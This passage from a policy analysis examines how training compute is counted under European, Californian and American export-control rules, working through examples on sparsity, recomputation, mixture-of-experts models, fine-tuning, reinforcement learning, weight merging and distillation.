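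The JRC study used data from the research group Epoch AI to compare the two methods on models for which developers had published enough detail. The estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The study suggests that developers report both estimates and that regulators combine them with a geometric mean, the square root of their product. If one estimate is 1.4 times the other, the mean is about 1.18 times the lower one. A large gap between the estimates would be a reason to investigate.

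The study recommends the hardware estimate if a regulator must choose one method, because it is simple, works for any training technique, and reveals less about the model's design. But a total taken from the chips does not show which operations served which purpose, so the study advises against excluding particular techniques from the count. The Commission excluded several, so providers under its rules will often need architectural detail to subtract them.

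### Dense and sparse peak speeds

Chip specifications can also be misleading. Recent Nvidia chips support structured sparsity, a format in which at least two of every four neighboring values in a matrix are zero. The chip skips the zeros and processes the matrix up to twice as fast. Manufacturers quote a "sparse" peak speed that includes the skipped multiplications. For the H100 at 16 bits, the sparse peak is about 1,979 trillion operations per second, and the dense peak is 989 trillion.

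One of the European Commission's examples is a language model that took 370,000 hours on H100s. The Commission uses the dense peak and assumes 50 percent utilization:

370,000 × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 6.5 × 10^23

Using the sparse peak with the same utilization would give 1.3 × 10^24. Neither figure is near a systemic-risk threshold, but the same mistake would cause a run of 9 × 10^25 operations to be counted as 1.8 × 10^26. The Commission's example uses the correct peak, but the Commission does not warn providers about this mistake. A counting rule could adopt the note in the American chip controls (Federal Register, 2025) that bases a chip's rating on its dense speed.

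The dense peak is usually right even when a developer trains with structured sparsity. A chip running at its full sparse speed is credited with 1,979 trillion operations per second but performs only about half of them. The JRC study says to count only operations on non-zero parameters, which fits the dense peak, but it also says that the hardware method must "substitute the according peak" for this kind of sparsity. A reader could take that to mean the sparse peak, which would count the skipped operations. As with numerical precision, U and the peak speed have to match, so an agency should state which peak it means.

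Mixture-of-experts models do not need this adjustment. The router sends tokens only to the chosen experts, and the chips then multiply ordinary dense matrices.

### Recomputed activations

During the forward pass, a model produces intermediate values called activations, which the backward pass needs. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so engineers often discard some and recompute them when the backward pass reaches their layer. Recomputing all of them adds a second forward pass of about 2N operations per token, which raises the total from 6N to 8N, or by a third.

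The European Commission says providers need not count recomputation done to save memory. The architectural formula already leaves it out. The hardware method includes it if U comes from the chips' counters, because the chips perform that work, but excludes it if U is model FLOP utilization, which is based only on the operations the model needs. A run of 9 × 10^25 operations by the formula would, with full recomputation, be 1.2 × 10^26 by the chips' counters.

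The European exclusion is sensible because recomputation reproduces values the computer has already calculated and does not improve the model. If recomputation counted, two developers could train identical models and get different counts because one had less memory.

The American statutes do not exclude recomputation, so a strict count of operations performed would include it and give the higher figure. If an agency counts only active parameters because those are the ones the chips used, it needs a further reason to leave out recomputation, which the chips also performed. It could say that the count covers the arithmetic needed to train the model once, without repeats that only save memory. That is a reasonable reading of computing power used for training, but the statutes do not require it, so it would help to give the agency express authority to decide which operations count.

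Developers try to avoid recomputing values that take many operations to produce. DeepSeek-V3's engineers recomputed some small normalization steps and one group of attention matrices, which adds about 3 percent, calculated from the matrix sizes in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. For V4, they built software to choose individual values to recompute, and they avoided those that take many operations. But developers short of memory may recompute much more, and an auditor would need to know how much.

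### What the 30 percent margin allows

Providers that rely on the Commission's 30 percent margin must record their assumptions and the uncertainty. If an American agency copied the margin, a developer that reported 9 × 10^25 operations would be giving a range of 6.3 × 10^25 to 1.17 × 10^26. That range includes the threshold of 10^26, so the agency could not tell from the report alone whether the law applied.

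The range excludes the threshold only when the reported figure is below about 7.7 × 10^25 or above about 1.43 × 10^26. Between those figures, the agency needs a rule for deciding whether the law applies. It could use the reported estimate, in which case a developer at 9 × 10^25 is outside the law unless better evidence appears. Using the top of the range would lower the effective threshold to a reported 7.7 × 10^25, and using the bottom would raise it to 1.43 × 10^26, although the number in the statute would stay the same.

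The European Commission does not say what happens when the range crosses the threshold. Its margin is best understood as a standard for estimates, since guidelines cannot raise the figure in the AI Act. A provider whose true total is above 10^25 meets the legal test even if it reported a lower figure in good faith, though that might matter when the Commission sets a fine. SB 53 has no margin, so a California developer at an estimated 9 × 10^25 bears the risk that a court will find the true figure is higher.

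The margin also lets developers choose a convenient number. A developer that believed its total was 1.1 × 10^26 could report 8.5 × 10^25 and still be within 30 percent. The agency could prevent this by requiring the developer's central estimate and treating the margin as an allowance for honest error. It should also require the developer to settle the counting questions first, because the choice of method can use up the whole margin. Full recomputation alone changes the total by a third, and the two methods in the JRC's comparison differ by 40 percent on average.

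### Dense models turned into mixtures of experts

A developer can build a mixture-of-experts model from a dense one by copying its feed-forward networks, adding a router and continuing to train. For example, a dense model with 400 billion parameters, 300 billion of them in feed-forward networks, takes 7.2 × 10^25 operations to train on 30 trillion tokens. If the developer then makes eight copies of each feed-forward network and the router sends each token to two of them, the new model has 2.5 trillion parameters, 700 billion of them active. Training it on another 6 trillion tokens takes 2.5 × 10^25 operations.

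If the count includes compute inherited from the earlier model, as the European guidelines require, the total is about 9.7 × 10^25, just under the American threshold. The first stage counts once, because copying the finished networks eight times involves no training. Each stage needs its own figure for active parameters, because an auditor who applied the new model's figure to all 36 trillion tokens would get 1.5 × 10^26.

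It is less clear which operations to count when the experts come from separately trained models. The JRC study uses the example of ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, combined into one mixture of experts. It recommends counting only the largest single figure, 10^25, on the grounds that the combination mostly reuses existing abilities. It also notes that a developer could hide operations by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, and says regulators could switch to the sum if that happened. The Commission's guidelines are stricter and include the compute used to train the weights that a provider combines or reuses, which gives 10^26. This rule is safer, since all ten runs produced parameters that ended up in the final model.

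### Whether total parameters are a better guide to capability

Counting only active parameters may understate what a sparse model can do, because every expert stores something learned in training, even if few of them work on any one token. DeepSeek's own tests give this objection some support. DeepSeek-V3 beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, on most benchmarks, including by 64.4 to 52.8 percent on MMLU-Pro and by 61.6 to 49.0 percent on a mathematics test. But Llama's training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations by the short formula, more than eleven times V3's count by active parameters. Counting by total parameters would give V3 the higher count, at 6.0 × 10^25.

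The comparison does not isolate the effect of total parameters, because V3 was newer and DeepSeek used different training data and methods. Llama was slightly better at predicting ordinary text, a test closer to what pre-training optimizes, with an error of 0.542 bits per byte against V3's 0.548. Total parameters also do not predict a later result. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the base version of V4-Flash beat that of DeepSeek-V3.2, from the V3 line, on most benchmarks, even though V4-Flash has fewer total and active parameters. Better design and data probably explain much of the gain.

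The same report attributes V4-Flash's weaker knowledge scores to its being smaller than V4-Pro. That fits the idea that idle parameters store facts, but V4-Pro also has nearly four times as many active parameters, which could also explain its higher scores. A sparse model is probably more capable than a dense one with the same number of active parameters and less capable than a dense one with the same total, but these results don't show where it falls between the two.

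Counting active parameters gives developers near the threshold a reason to choose sparse designs. V4-Pro could train on about 340 trillion tokens, ten times as many as it did, before its pre-training reached 10^26 operations. But developers already have a strong commercial reason to choose sparse designs. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, which DeepSeek describes as much cheaper than training a dense model of 72 or 405 billion parameters.

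If sparse models prove much more capable than expected from their operation counts, a legislature could lower the threshold or add a separate one for total parameters. An agency with the power to weight operations, as in the model clause, might try to get a similar result by counting each operation in a sparse model several times. To match a count based on total parameters, it would have to multiply by 18 for DeepSeek-V3 and by 33 for V4-Pro. The agency would then in effect be measuring model size under a statute that tells it to count training operations.

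## Combined training stages and fine-tuning: which runs belong to one model

Developers rarely finish a language model in a single training run. They pre-train it, fine-tune it, train it further with reinforcement learning, sometimes average its weights with those of other versions, and may update it again after release. Another company may then download the weights and continue training. The American and European thresholds both count compute cumulatively, but the rules differ on which stages to include and how to treat later training by a second company.

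### Four stages and their operations

Pre-training clearly counts, but it isn't always obvious where one run ends and another begins. A developer could stop at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, save the weights and load them into a second run of 2 × 10^25. Neither run alone passes the American threshold of 10^26, but counted together they total 1.19 × 10^26.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller and more selective set of examples, such as instructions paired with good answers. Pistillo and Villalobos point out in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) that fine-tuning and pre-training use the same basic operations and differ only in the amount of training, the type of data and the effects. If an agency counted only pre-training, it would need a definition that separates the two, and a developer could relabel the end of pre-training as fine-tuning.

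In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts at a task, which a program or another model scores, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This stage changes the model's parameters, so it belongs in the total, but much of its compute goes into generating and scoring attempts rather than updating the parameters.

Weight merging averages the corresponding parameters of several models. Averaging four models with 500 billion parameters each takes about 2 × 10^12 operations, fewer than training one of them on a single token. The merged model's compute count is therefore practically zero unless it includes the operations used to train the original models.

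SB 53 names fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not merging, which would have to come under "other material modifications." The European Commission covers all four stages with a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

### Attempts generated during reinforcement learning

Developers seldom publish reinforcement learning's share of training compute, but the figures they have released suggest it has grown quickly. DeepSeek reported about 5,000 chip-hours for all of DeepSeek-V3's post-training in 2024, less than 0.2 percent of the total. A year later, its report on DeepSeek-V3.2 put the post-training budget at more than 10 percent of the cost of pre-training. In July 2025, xAI said it had run reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model at pre-training scale. These are the companies' own statements, and neither cost nor chip-hours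 convert exactly into operations.

As reinforcement learning's share of training compute grows, it matters more how attempts are counted. Suppose pre-training a model with 200 billion active parameters took 9 × 10^25 operations. During reinforcement learning, the model generates 20 trillion tokens of attempts. The developer trains on 5 trillion of them and discards the rest, for example because every attempt at a task failed and gave the model nothing to imitate.

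Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about 2N operations, so all the attempts together take 2 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 8 × 10^24 operations. Training on the selected tokens takes the usual 6ND, which is 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12), or 6 × 10^24 operations.

| Operations counted in reinforcement learning | Amount | Total with pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the selected attempts | 6 × 10^24 | 9.6 × 10^25 |
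| The same, plus generating the selected attempts | 8 × 10^24 | 9.8 × 10^25 |
| The same, plus generating the discarded attempts | 1.4 × 10^25 | 1.04 × 10^26 |

Only the last rule puts the model over the American threshold. That rule is also the most natural reading of SB 53, because the statute includes reinforcement learning as a whole and a developer cannot do reinforcement learning without generating attempts.

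The European Commission does not mention these attempts. The closest rule in its guidelines requires providers to count discarded samples of private synthetic data. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count, because the provider needed them all to find the 10. The same reasoning applies to attempts, even though the discarded ones never changed a parameter. Leaving them out would lower the count most for developers who select most heavily, and selection is part of what makes the method work.

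Compute used to score the attempts should count under the Commission's general rule, since the scores contribute to the model's capabilities. The Commission excludes compute used to train auxiliary models, such as the reward models that do the scoring, but not compute used to run them. A reward model as large as the main one would use another 8 × 10^24 operations to process the 20 trillion tokens.

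The exclusion also conflicts with the requirement in the Commission's guidelines that providers include any compute that directly contributes to updating a model's parameters. The exclusion applies even when the auxiliary model and the main model are the same, and training a model to score its own answers updates its parameters. An agency could avoid the conflict by limiting the exclusion to separate models.

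### Experiments, evaluations and abandoned runs

Before a large run, developers usually train smaller models to test their data and settings. The European Commission lets providers leave the compute for this work out of their count if the work improves the final model only through "lessons learnt by humans." They can also leave out compute for purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). An evaluation would no longer be purely diagnostic if the developer trained the model on the resulting transcripts.

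Without these exclusions, a developer would have to divide the compute from years of research among its later models, and the totals would depend more on accounting choices than on the models. The exclusion for experiments stops applying to a run when the developer reuses its weights. Suppose a developer makes three test runs of 5 × 10^24 operations each and continues training from the best one. The best run counts because the final model contains its parameters, but the other two seem to be exploratory research that the developer can omit.

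Letting a provider count only the best of three training runs is hard to reconcile with the rule on discarded samples, under which a provider that picks the best 10 of 100 samples counts all 100. The difference is defensible in practice because samples come from one process with one record, while abandoned runs can be scattered across teams and years. An agency that adopts both rules should say so openly, or developers will argue that one overrides the other.

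SB 53 does not mention experiments. The count starts with "the original training run," so a run that produced different weights probably does not count.

### Branches, merges and variants

Suppose a developer makes four copies of a small starting model, trains each on different data with 3 × 10^25 operations, and averages the four sets of weights. Ignoring the starting model's compute, the European Commission's rule on combined weights gives a total of 1.2 × 10^26. This is above the American threshold, although each copy used less than a third of that threshold. Under the JRC study's suggestion for combined experts, only the largest component would count, giving 3 × 10^25.

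SB 53 is less clear, because it refers to one original run and one earlier foundation model. A developer could argue that the merged model has four original runs and that the statute does not require adding their operations together. The better answer is that the developer used all 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train the final model's weights, but the agency could make this explicit in a counting rule.

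The sum is correct only if the branches share little earlier training. If the developer pre-trains one model with 2 × 10^25 operations and then gives each of four copies another 1 × 10^25, each branch has a total of 3 × 10^25. Adding the four totals gives 1.2 × 10^26 again, but the developer performed only 6 × 10^25 operations, because the sum counts the shared pre-training four times. An auditor therefore needs a family tree of the model showing the operations used at each stage, as well as a total for each branch.

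Developers also make variants that they never merge. Suppose a European provider pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, then makes separate versions for conversation, coding and images, using another 6 × 10^23 operations for each. If each version's total includes only the shared pre-training and its own additional training, that total is 9.6 × 10^24, below the European threshold of 10^25. But the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. If the total covers all three versions, it is 1.08 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

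The guidelines do not specify which figure to use. The Commission's general rule supports the lower one, because work on the image version does not contribute to the coding version. The broad definition of a model seems to have a different purpose, which is to keep a provider's duties in force across updates.

The Commission expects providers below the threshold to monitor their compute throughout the model's life, including after release, and to notify it within two weeks if the total reaches the threshold or they learn that it will. But recital 111 of the AI Act describes cumulative computation as work to improve a model "prior to deployment." A provider whose model crossed 10^25 only through later updates could use those words to dispute the count. SB 53 has no such limit and includes any subsequent fine-tuning.

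### When another company does the later training

When different companies train a model, regulators need a rule for who must comply as well as a rule for adding up the compute from each stage. The European Commission treats later development by or for the original provider as part of the same model. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

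The test is relative because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more operations. A company that modifies a model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations meets the test if the modification uses more than 1 × 10^24. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the modification must use more than 2 × 10^25. If the original model carries systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to carry it too, and the new provider must notify the Commission.

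Modifiers often do not know how much compute the original model took. If they cannot reasonably find out or estimate it, they use a fallback limit. For a model with systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22. These limits assume the smallest original model in each class, so a modifier that lacks the information faces a stricter test through no fault of its own. If an original model without systemic risk took 9 × 10^24 operations, the true limit is 3 × 10^24, about 90 times the fallback. Modifiers therefore have a strong reason to ask the original provider for the figure.

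The one-third test can also leave a model above the European threshold with no provider responsible for systemic risk. If a company uses 2 × 10^24 operations to modify a model that another provider trained with 9 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25. The company does not become a provider under the indicative test, because its modification used 22 percent of the original compute, and the original provider's model is still below the 10^25 threshold. The Commission could rely on the broader standard of significant change, but the company would have no clear warning.

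The Bureau of Industry and Security used a different test in the unenforced export-control entry 4E091. Fine-tuning counted toward the entry's threshold of 10^26 operations, but published weights were exempt, and so were models that companies derived from them with limited extra training. The bureau wanted people to be able to fine-tune published models for beneficial uses without an export license.

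In the rule's preamble, the bureau put the limit at 2 × 10^25 additional operations or 25 percent, whichever was higher, but the National Law Review and Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* both give the fixed figure as 2.5 × 10^25. The latter is probably the intended figure, since it is exactly 25 percent of the entry's threshold.

In the preamble and the National Law Review, the 25 percent is a share of the operations needed for the most advanced published model, but Perkins Coie describes it as a share of total training operations. On the first reading, the allowance rises as the most advanced published model takes more operations to train. If that model took 2 × 10^26 operations, a company could add 5 × 10^25 to any published model. A company that added 5.5 × 10^25 to the most advanced one would therefore lose its exemption. On the second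 reading it would keep the exemption, because its total would be 2.55 × 10^26 and its limit about 6.4 × 10^25.

Under California's vetoed SB 1047, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model and become its developer, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A version fine-tuned with less compute would have been a "derivative," and the original developer would also have had to guard against critical harms from it. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the fine-tuning threshold along with the main one. The final bill also required the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million, according to Pistillo and Villalobos.

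| Test | Figure | Compared with | Effect of passing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission guidelines | More than one-third | The original model's compute | The modifier becomes a provider |
| Entry 4E091 | More than 2.5 × 10^25 or 25 percent, whichever is higher | For the 25 percent, compute needed for the most advanced published model | The derived model loses its exemption |
| SB 1047 | At least 3 × 10^25 | None (a fixed amount) | The fine-tuned version becomes a covered model in its own right |

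A company can stay within such limits by modifying a model in steps. Suppose it takes a published model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations and modifies it three times, using 1.5 × 10^25 operations each time. The modifications add exactly 25 percent, 20 percent and about 17 percent to the compute already used. No step exceeds a limit of one-third or 25 percent, but together the steps add 75 percent to the original compute and bring the total to 1.05 × 10^26 operations.

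The Commission does not say whether to add successive modifications when applying the one-third test. Entry 4E091 would probably have required adding the three steps, because the bureau's limit applied to all the additional training on published weights. The total of 4.5 × 10^25 would then have exceeded the limit of 2.5 × 10^25. But the company might have restarted the count by publishing the weights after each step, since each new version would then have begun from published weights. SB 1047's fine-tuning test would not have applied, because the original model was below 10^26.

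An agency could prevent a company from staying under the threshold through a series of small modifications by measuring them together against the last version that someone else trained. It would still need a rule for models that several companies modify in turn. Adding up all the companies' compute gives the right total for the model, but it could make the last company responsible for work it did not do.

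### California's open-weight dilemma

SB 53 has no percentage test for companies that build on someone else's model. Curl (2025) argues in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* that this creates a dilemma for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. If a company must count the base model's pre-training compute, the law may cover businesses that have little to do with frontier AI. Curl's example is Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively and might become a frontier developer by fine-tuning one for customer service.

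Cumulative counting would be odd when a company fine-tunes another developer's model. Suppose a developer trained an open-weight model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens, using 1.2 × 10^26 operations. A travel company that fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens of customer messages adds 3 × 10^21 operations, or 0.0025 percent. Under cumulative counting, the travel company would count as having trained a model above the threshold.

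If a company that fine-tunes another developer's model counts only its own operations, capable models can stay below a threshold of 10^26 operations. For example, a company that used 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model further, after the original developer had used 1.2 × 10^26, would report only 9 × 10^25 for a model with a total of 2.1 × 10^26. Curl names Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI as application developers that could fine-tune open-weight models to frontier level with little oversight.

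He thinks the statute favors cumulative counting, and two published summaries support that reading. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* refers to "cumulative compute" from initial training and later modifications, and Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) includes all later modifications "applied to the model." Neither summary addresses a base model from another company. SB 53 describes the later training as applied by "the developer" to an earlier foundation model, but it does not specify who must have carried out the original run.

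The definition of a frontier developer supports the narrower reading, because it depends on the computing power the person has used or intends to use. The travel company used 3 × 10^21 operations, not 1.2 × 10^26, so a court could find that the fine-tuned model is a frontier model but that the company is not a frontier developer. That result would be sensible for the travel company, but it would also exempt the company that added 9 × 10^25 operations.

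For now, other limits reduce the dilemma's practical effect. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that most of SB 53's requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so many application companies would have few duties under either reading. The open-weight models discussed earlier were also trained with well under 10^26 operations. Even a company that started from Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, would have to add more than 6 × 10^25 to reach the threshold.

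The question will become more pressing as open models get larger, and companies that build on them may not know the base model's total training compute. Curl points out that Alibaba did not disclose the compute used for Qwen, so downstream companies and regulators have to guess. If a developer publishes the number of active parameters and training tokens, others can estimate pre-training compute with the formula, but the compute used for reinforcement learning may remain unknown.

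Curl proposes keeping the cumulative count but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business, which would include Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. He suggests that California's Department of Technology adopt this definition, but the department can only recommend changes to the definitions, as Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers* also reports.

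An agency authorized to set the counting rules could not adopt Curl's definition either, because the definition concerns a company's business and not its computing operations. The agency could achieve part of the same result with a counting rule. For example, it could add the base model's compute to a company's count only if the company's own training exceeded a set share of that compute. A share of 10 percent would exclude the travel company and include the company that added 75 percent. But the agency would then be choosing which companies the law covers, so it would need clear authority to decide which operations count.

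### Counting fine-tuning only above 15 percent

Executive Order 14110 did not mention fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos, writing about the order, recommend counting fine-tuning toward the threshold only when it exceeds 15 percent of the compute used to train the original model, whether in one step or several. Under this rule, all the fine-tuning in the three-step example counts, and the total is 1.05 × 10^26 operations.

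They prefer this to counting everything because ordinary fine-tuning is small and very common. It typically costs less than 1 percent as much as pre-training, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024. They estimate that fine-tuning above 15 percent at the scale of the American threshold would cost over $15 million, so the rule would affect only large organizations.

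The 15 percent figure is based on the smallest improvement that researchers can reliably detect. In the Chinchilla paper, a 2022 DeepMind study of how to divide compute between model size and data, loss varied by about 1 percent from random causes. To be 95 percent confident of an improvement, a researcher needs to see loss fall by about 2 percent. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, a 2 percent fall takes 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144, times as much compute. This is a 14.4 percent increase, which was rounded up to 15.

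This result depends heavily on the exponent. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.05, used earlier to compare precisions, the same 2 percent reduction in loss takes about 50 percent more compute. The Chinchilla exponent also applies only to the part of the loss above a floor that training cannot remove. By the paper's formula, only about an eighth of the Chinchilla model's total loss is above that floor, so reducing the total by 2 percent would take roughly three times the compute.

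Fine-tuning can also improve particular skills with far less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos describe three model families whose test scores rose after fine-tuning with less than 10 percent of the original compute. They also cite a method called UL2R, which can greatly improve performance on some tasks using 0.1 to 1 percent of the pre-training compute. So 15 percent is better understood as a convenient cutoff than as the point where new capabilities appear. It may be too low to indicate general improvement and too high to indicate new skills in one field.

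One of their examples also seems to contain a mistake. They write that, under a 15 percent rule, models trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations would fall within the American threshold of 10^26. Adding 15 percent gives only about 1.7 × 10^25. The original model would need about 8.7 × 10^25 operations for a 15 percent addition to reach the threshold.

The rule would in effect raise the threshold for some developers. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model could add 1.3 × 10^25 of fine-tuning (14.4 percent) and still report 9 × 10^25, although the actual total would be 1.03 × 10^26. Another 10^24 operations would bring the fine-tuning above 15 percent and the reported total to 1.04 × 10^26. A model could be trained with almost 1.15 × 10^26 operations without being covered by the law.

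Developers gain little from this exception when they fine-tune their own models, because they already have the records and adding a small stage to the compute total takes almost no work. The exception is more useful to other companies that fine-tune the model, because it spares them the burden of becoming regulated developers. An agency could therefore count every stage in the model's total and use a percentage only to decide when a second company takes on the developer's duties.

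SB 53 leaves less room for this kind of rule than the executive order did. Its count includes "any subsequent fine-tuning," so an agency applying the same words in New York could not exclude a developer's own fine-tuning for being below 15 percent. Because "material" is more flexible, the agency could use a percentage to define which "other material modifications" count, but fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would still count from the first operation.

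## Distillation and synthetic data: whether the teacher model's training counts

Fine-tuning starts from an existing model's weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on material produced by another, the teacher, without using the teacher's weights. Training the teacher can take many times more operations than training the student, so a rule that includes the teacher's training can multiply the student's count.

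### Probabilities, text and three costs

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In the form of distillation that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. Suppose a sentence begins "The sky was." The teacher gives 60 percent to "blue," 30 percent to "gray" and 10 percent to "clear," and the student gives 80, 10 and 10 percent. A common measure of the mismatch multiplies each teacher probability, p, by the logarithm of its ratio to the student's probability, q, and adds the results:

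0.6 × ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.16

Training adjusts the student's parameters to bring this figure closer to zero.

Companies that sell access to a model often provide only its text, so a student's developer may have to train on that instead. The student then gets only the token the teacher chose, such as "gray," and learns less from each example. But the method works with any model that answers questions, and the answers are ordinary synthetic data.

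Both methods have up to three costs: training the student, running the teacher, and training the teacher in the first place. For dense models, the full total is:

C = 6 × S × D + 2 × T × G + C(teacher)

S and T are the student's and teacher's parameter counts, D is the number of tokens the student trains on, G is the number of tokens the teacher processes or generates, and C(teacher) is the teacher's own training compute. Running the teacher takes only a forward pass, but the teacher is usually larger than the student. If the teacher has ten times as many parameters, generating a token takes 20S operations and training the student on it takes 6S.

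With the probability method, the teacher can process text that people wrote and add only its probabilities. Those probabilities are still data that the teacher generated, and an agency should state this in its rule. Otherwise, a developer could argue that the training text is public and not synthetic.

### How much a student gains

In early 2025, researchers at Stanford University and other institutions published s1, a version of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba. They had a Google model write out its reasoning on about 59,000 questions, then trained the Qwen model on 1,000 of the results. The Qwen model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a set of 30 hard problems, rose from 26.7 to 50 percent. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. At full 16-bit speed, the chips could have performed at most 2.5 × 10^19 operations in that time,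 less than a hundred-thousandth of the roughly 3.5 × 10^24 used to pre-train the Qwen model.

In its 2025 paper on the R1 reasoning model, DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning. It trained one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 and another with large-scale reinforcement learning. On the same examination, the distilled model scored 72.6 percent and the other scored 47 percent. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the distilled model went through them twice, the distillation took about 1.6 × 10^21 operations, or 0.05 percent of the pre-training compute.

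These students started with most of their general ability, and a mathematics test measures only part of what a model can do. The results show that a small amount of teaching can add a valuable skill to a capable model, but not that it can replace pre-training.

Savings in pre-training appear to be smaller. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a 2023 experiment in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute, a factor of 2.5. They still estimate a saving of up to about ten times, based partly on older student models that were up to ten times smaller than their teachers. A smaller model takes fewer operations per token but may also be less capable than its teacher, so the size ratio does not measure the compute saved at equal capability.

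### The same student under two codes

The European Commission counts the forward passes that generate a student model's training data, including those for discarded samples, if the data is not publicly accessible. It excludes the compute used to train the teacher, which it calls a "parent" model, and gives no reason. This exclusion is hard to reconcile with the Commission's general rule that providers count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, because the student would have had nothing useful to learn from an untrained teacher.

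The Commission applies the exclusion even when the parent and the student are the same model. But that model's pre-training still counts, even if the model later learned from its own answers, because the pre-training directly updated its parameters.

The Bureau of Industry and Security took a different approach in its notes to entry 4E091, the export control on model weights. The notes apply a test in stages:

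1. Did more than 10 percent of the student's operations involve training on unpublished data from a single model? If not, neither the teacher's training nor the generation counts.
2. If so, the operations used to generate the data count.
3. If the teacher's parameters are also unpublished, the operations used to train the teacher count as well.

A hypothetical student model has 200 billion parameters and was trained on about 33 trillion tokens, using 4 × 10^25 operations. Its teacher has 500 billion parameters and took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. The teacher generated 10 trillion of the student's training tokens, which took 2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 1 × 10^25, operations. About 30 percent of the student's training used the teacher's data, well above the 10 percent limit.

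If both the teacher and the data are unpublished, the student's count is 5 × 10^25 under the guidelines and 3.5 × 10^26 under the notes, seven times as much. The student exceeds the European threshold of 10^25 either way. If an American agency had to choose between the two rules, its choice would determine whether the student exceeded 10^26.

| Teacher and data | Commission guidelines | 4E091 notes |
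|---|---|---|
| Both unpublished | 5 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| Published teacher, unpublished data | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |
| Published data, either kind of teacher | 4 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| Both unpublished, but only 3.3 trillion tokens generated | 4.3 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |

In the last row, the teacher's data makes up just under 10 percent of the student's training data, so it is not counted under the notes, and the guidelines give the higher count. If the teacher's data came to 3.4 trillion tokens, its share would be just over 10 percent and the count under the notes would jump to about 3.4 × 10^26. An agency could avoid the jump by adding the teacher's training compute in proportion to the teacher's share of the student's data. A 30 percent share would add 9 × 10^25 operations, for a total of 1.4 × 10^26.

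Neither the notes nor a proportional rule would have much effect on the kind of distillation that uses the least compute. In DeepSeek's experiment, the teacher's examples accounted for perhaps 0.05 percent of the student's total operations. That share is far below the 10 percent limit because the notes count pre-training and all later training in the total. A proportional rule would add 0.05 percent of the teacher's training to the student's count, or 1.5 × 10^23 operations for a teacher trained with 3 × 10^26. When a few good examples can teach a student so much, the share of operations is a poor measure of what it gains.

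### What publication changes

The export rule's exemption for published teachers makes sense because restricting a teacher's students does less to keep the technology from foreign rivals once anyone can download the teacher's weights. A safety law has a different purpose, and a student of a published teacher can be just as capable as a student of a secret one. An agency that copied the rule's notes into a safety law would therefore need another reason to count the two students' compute differently.

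The Commission excludes public synthetic data because providers may not be able to tell it from other public data. DeepSeek's experience supports this concern, since the company said in material published with its 2025 *Nature* article on R1 that some web pages in its pre-training data contained many answers from OpenAI models, although it had not deliberately included such answers. A developer that collects trillions of tokens from the web cannot determine which model wrote each page or how many operations that took.

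This reason does not apply to a provider that generates the data itself and publishes it. The provider in the example could remove 1 × 10^25 operations from its count by posting the 10 trillion tokens online, although it would know where they came from. Most companies would not want to give competitors such valuable data, but one close to a threshold might. An agency could limit the exclusion to public data that the developer did not generate.

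The agency should also set a date for checking whether data is public. Neither code says whether data must be public when training begins or only when the developer calculates its total. If later publication is enough, a developer could train on unpublished data, then post it just before release to lower its count.

### Rivals, several teachers and chains

Many developers use teacher models they do not own. A company that pays a rival for access knows how many tokens it bought, but usually not how many parameters the rival's model has. To generate 100 billion tokens, a teacher with 50 billion active parameters would use 1 × 10^22 operations, and one with 500 billion would use 1 × 10^23. These estimates differ by a factor of ten, but even the higher one is only 0.1 percent of the American threshold. A developer near the threshold could therefore give a rough upper estimate of the compute used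 for generation.

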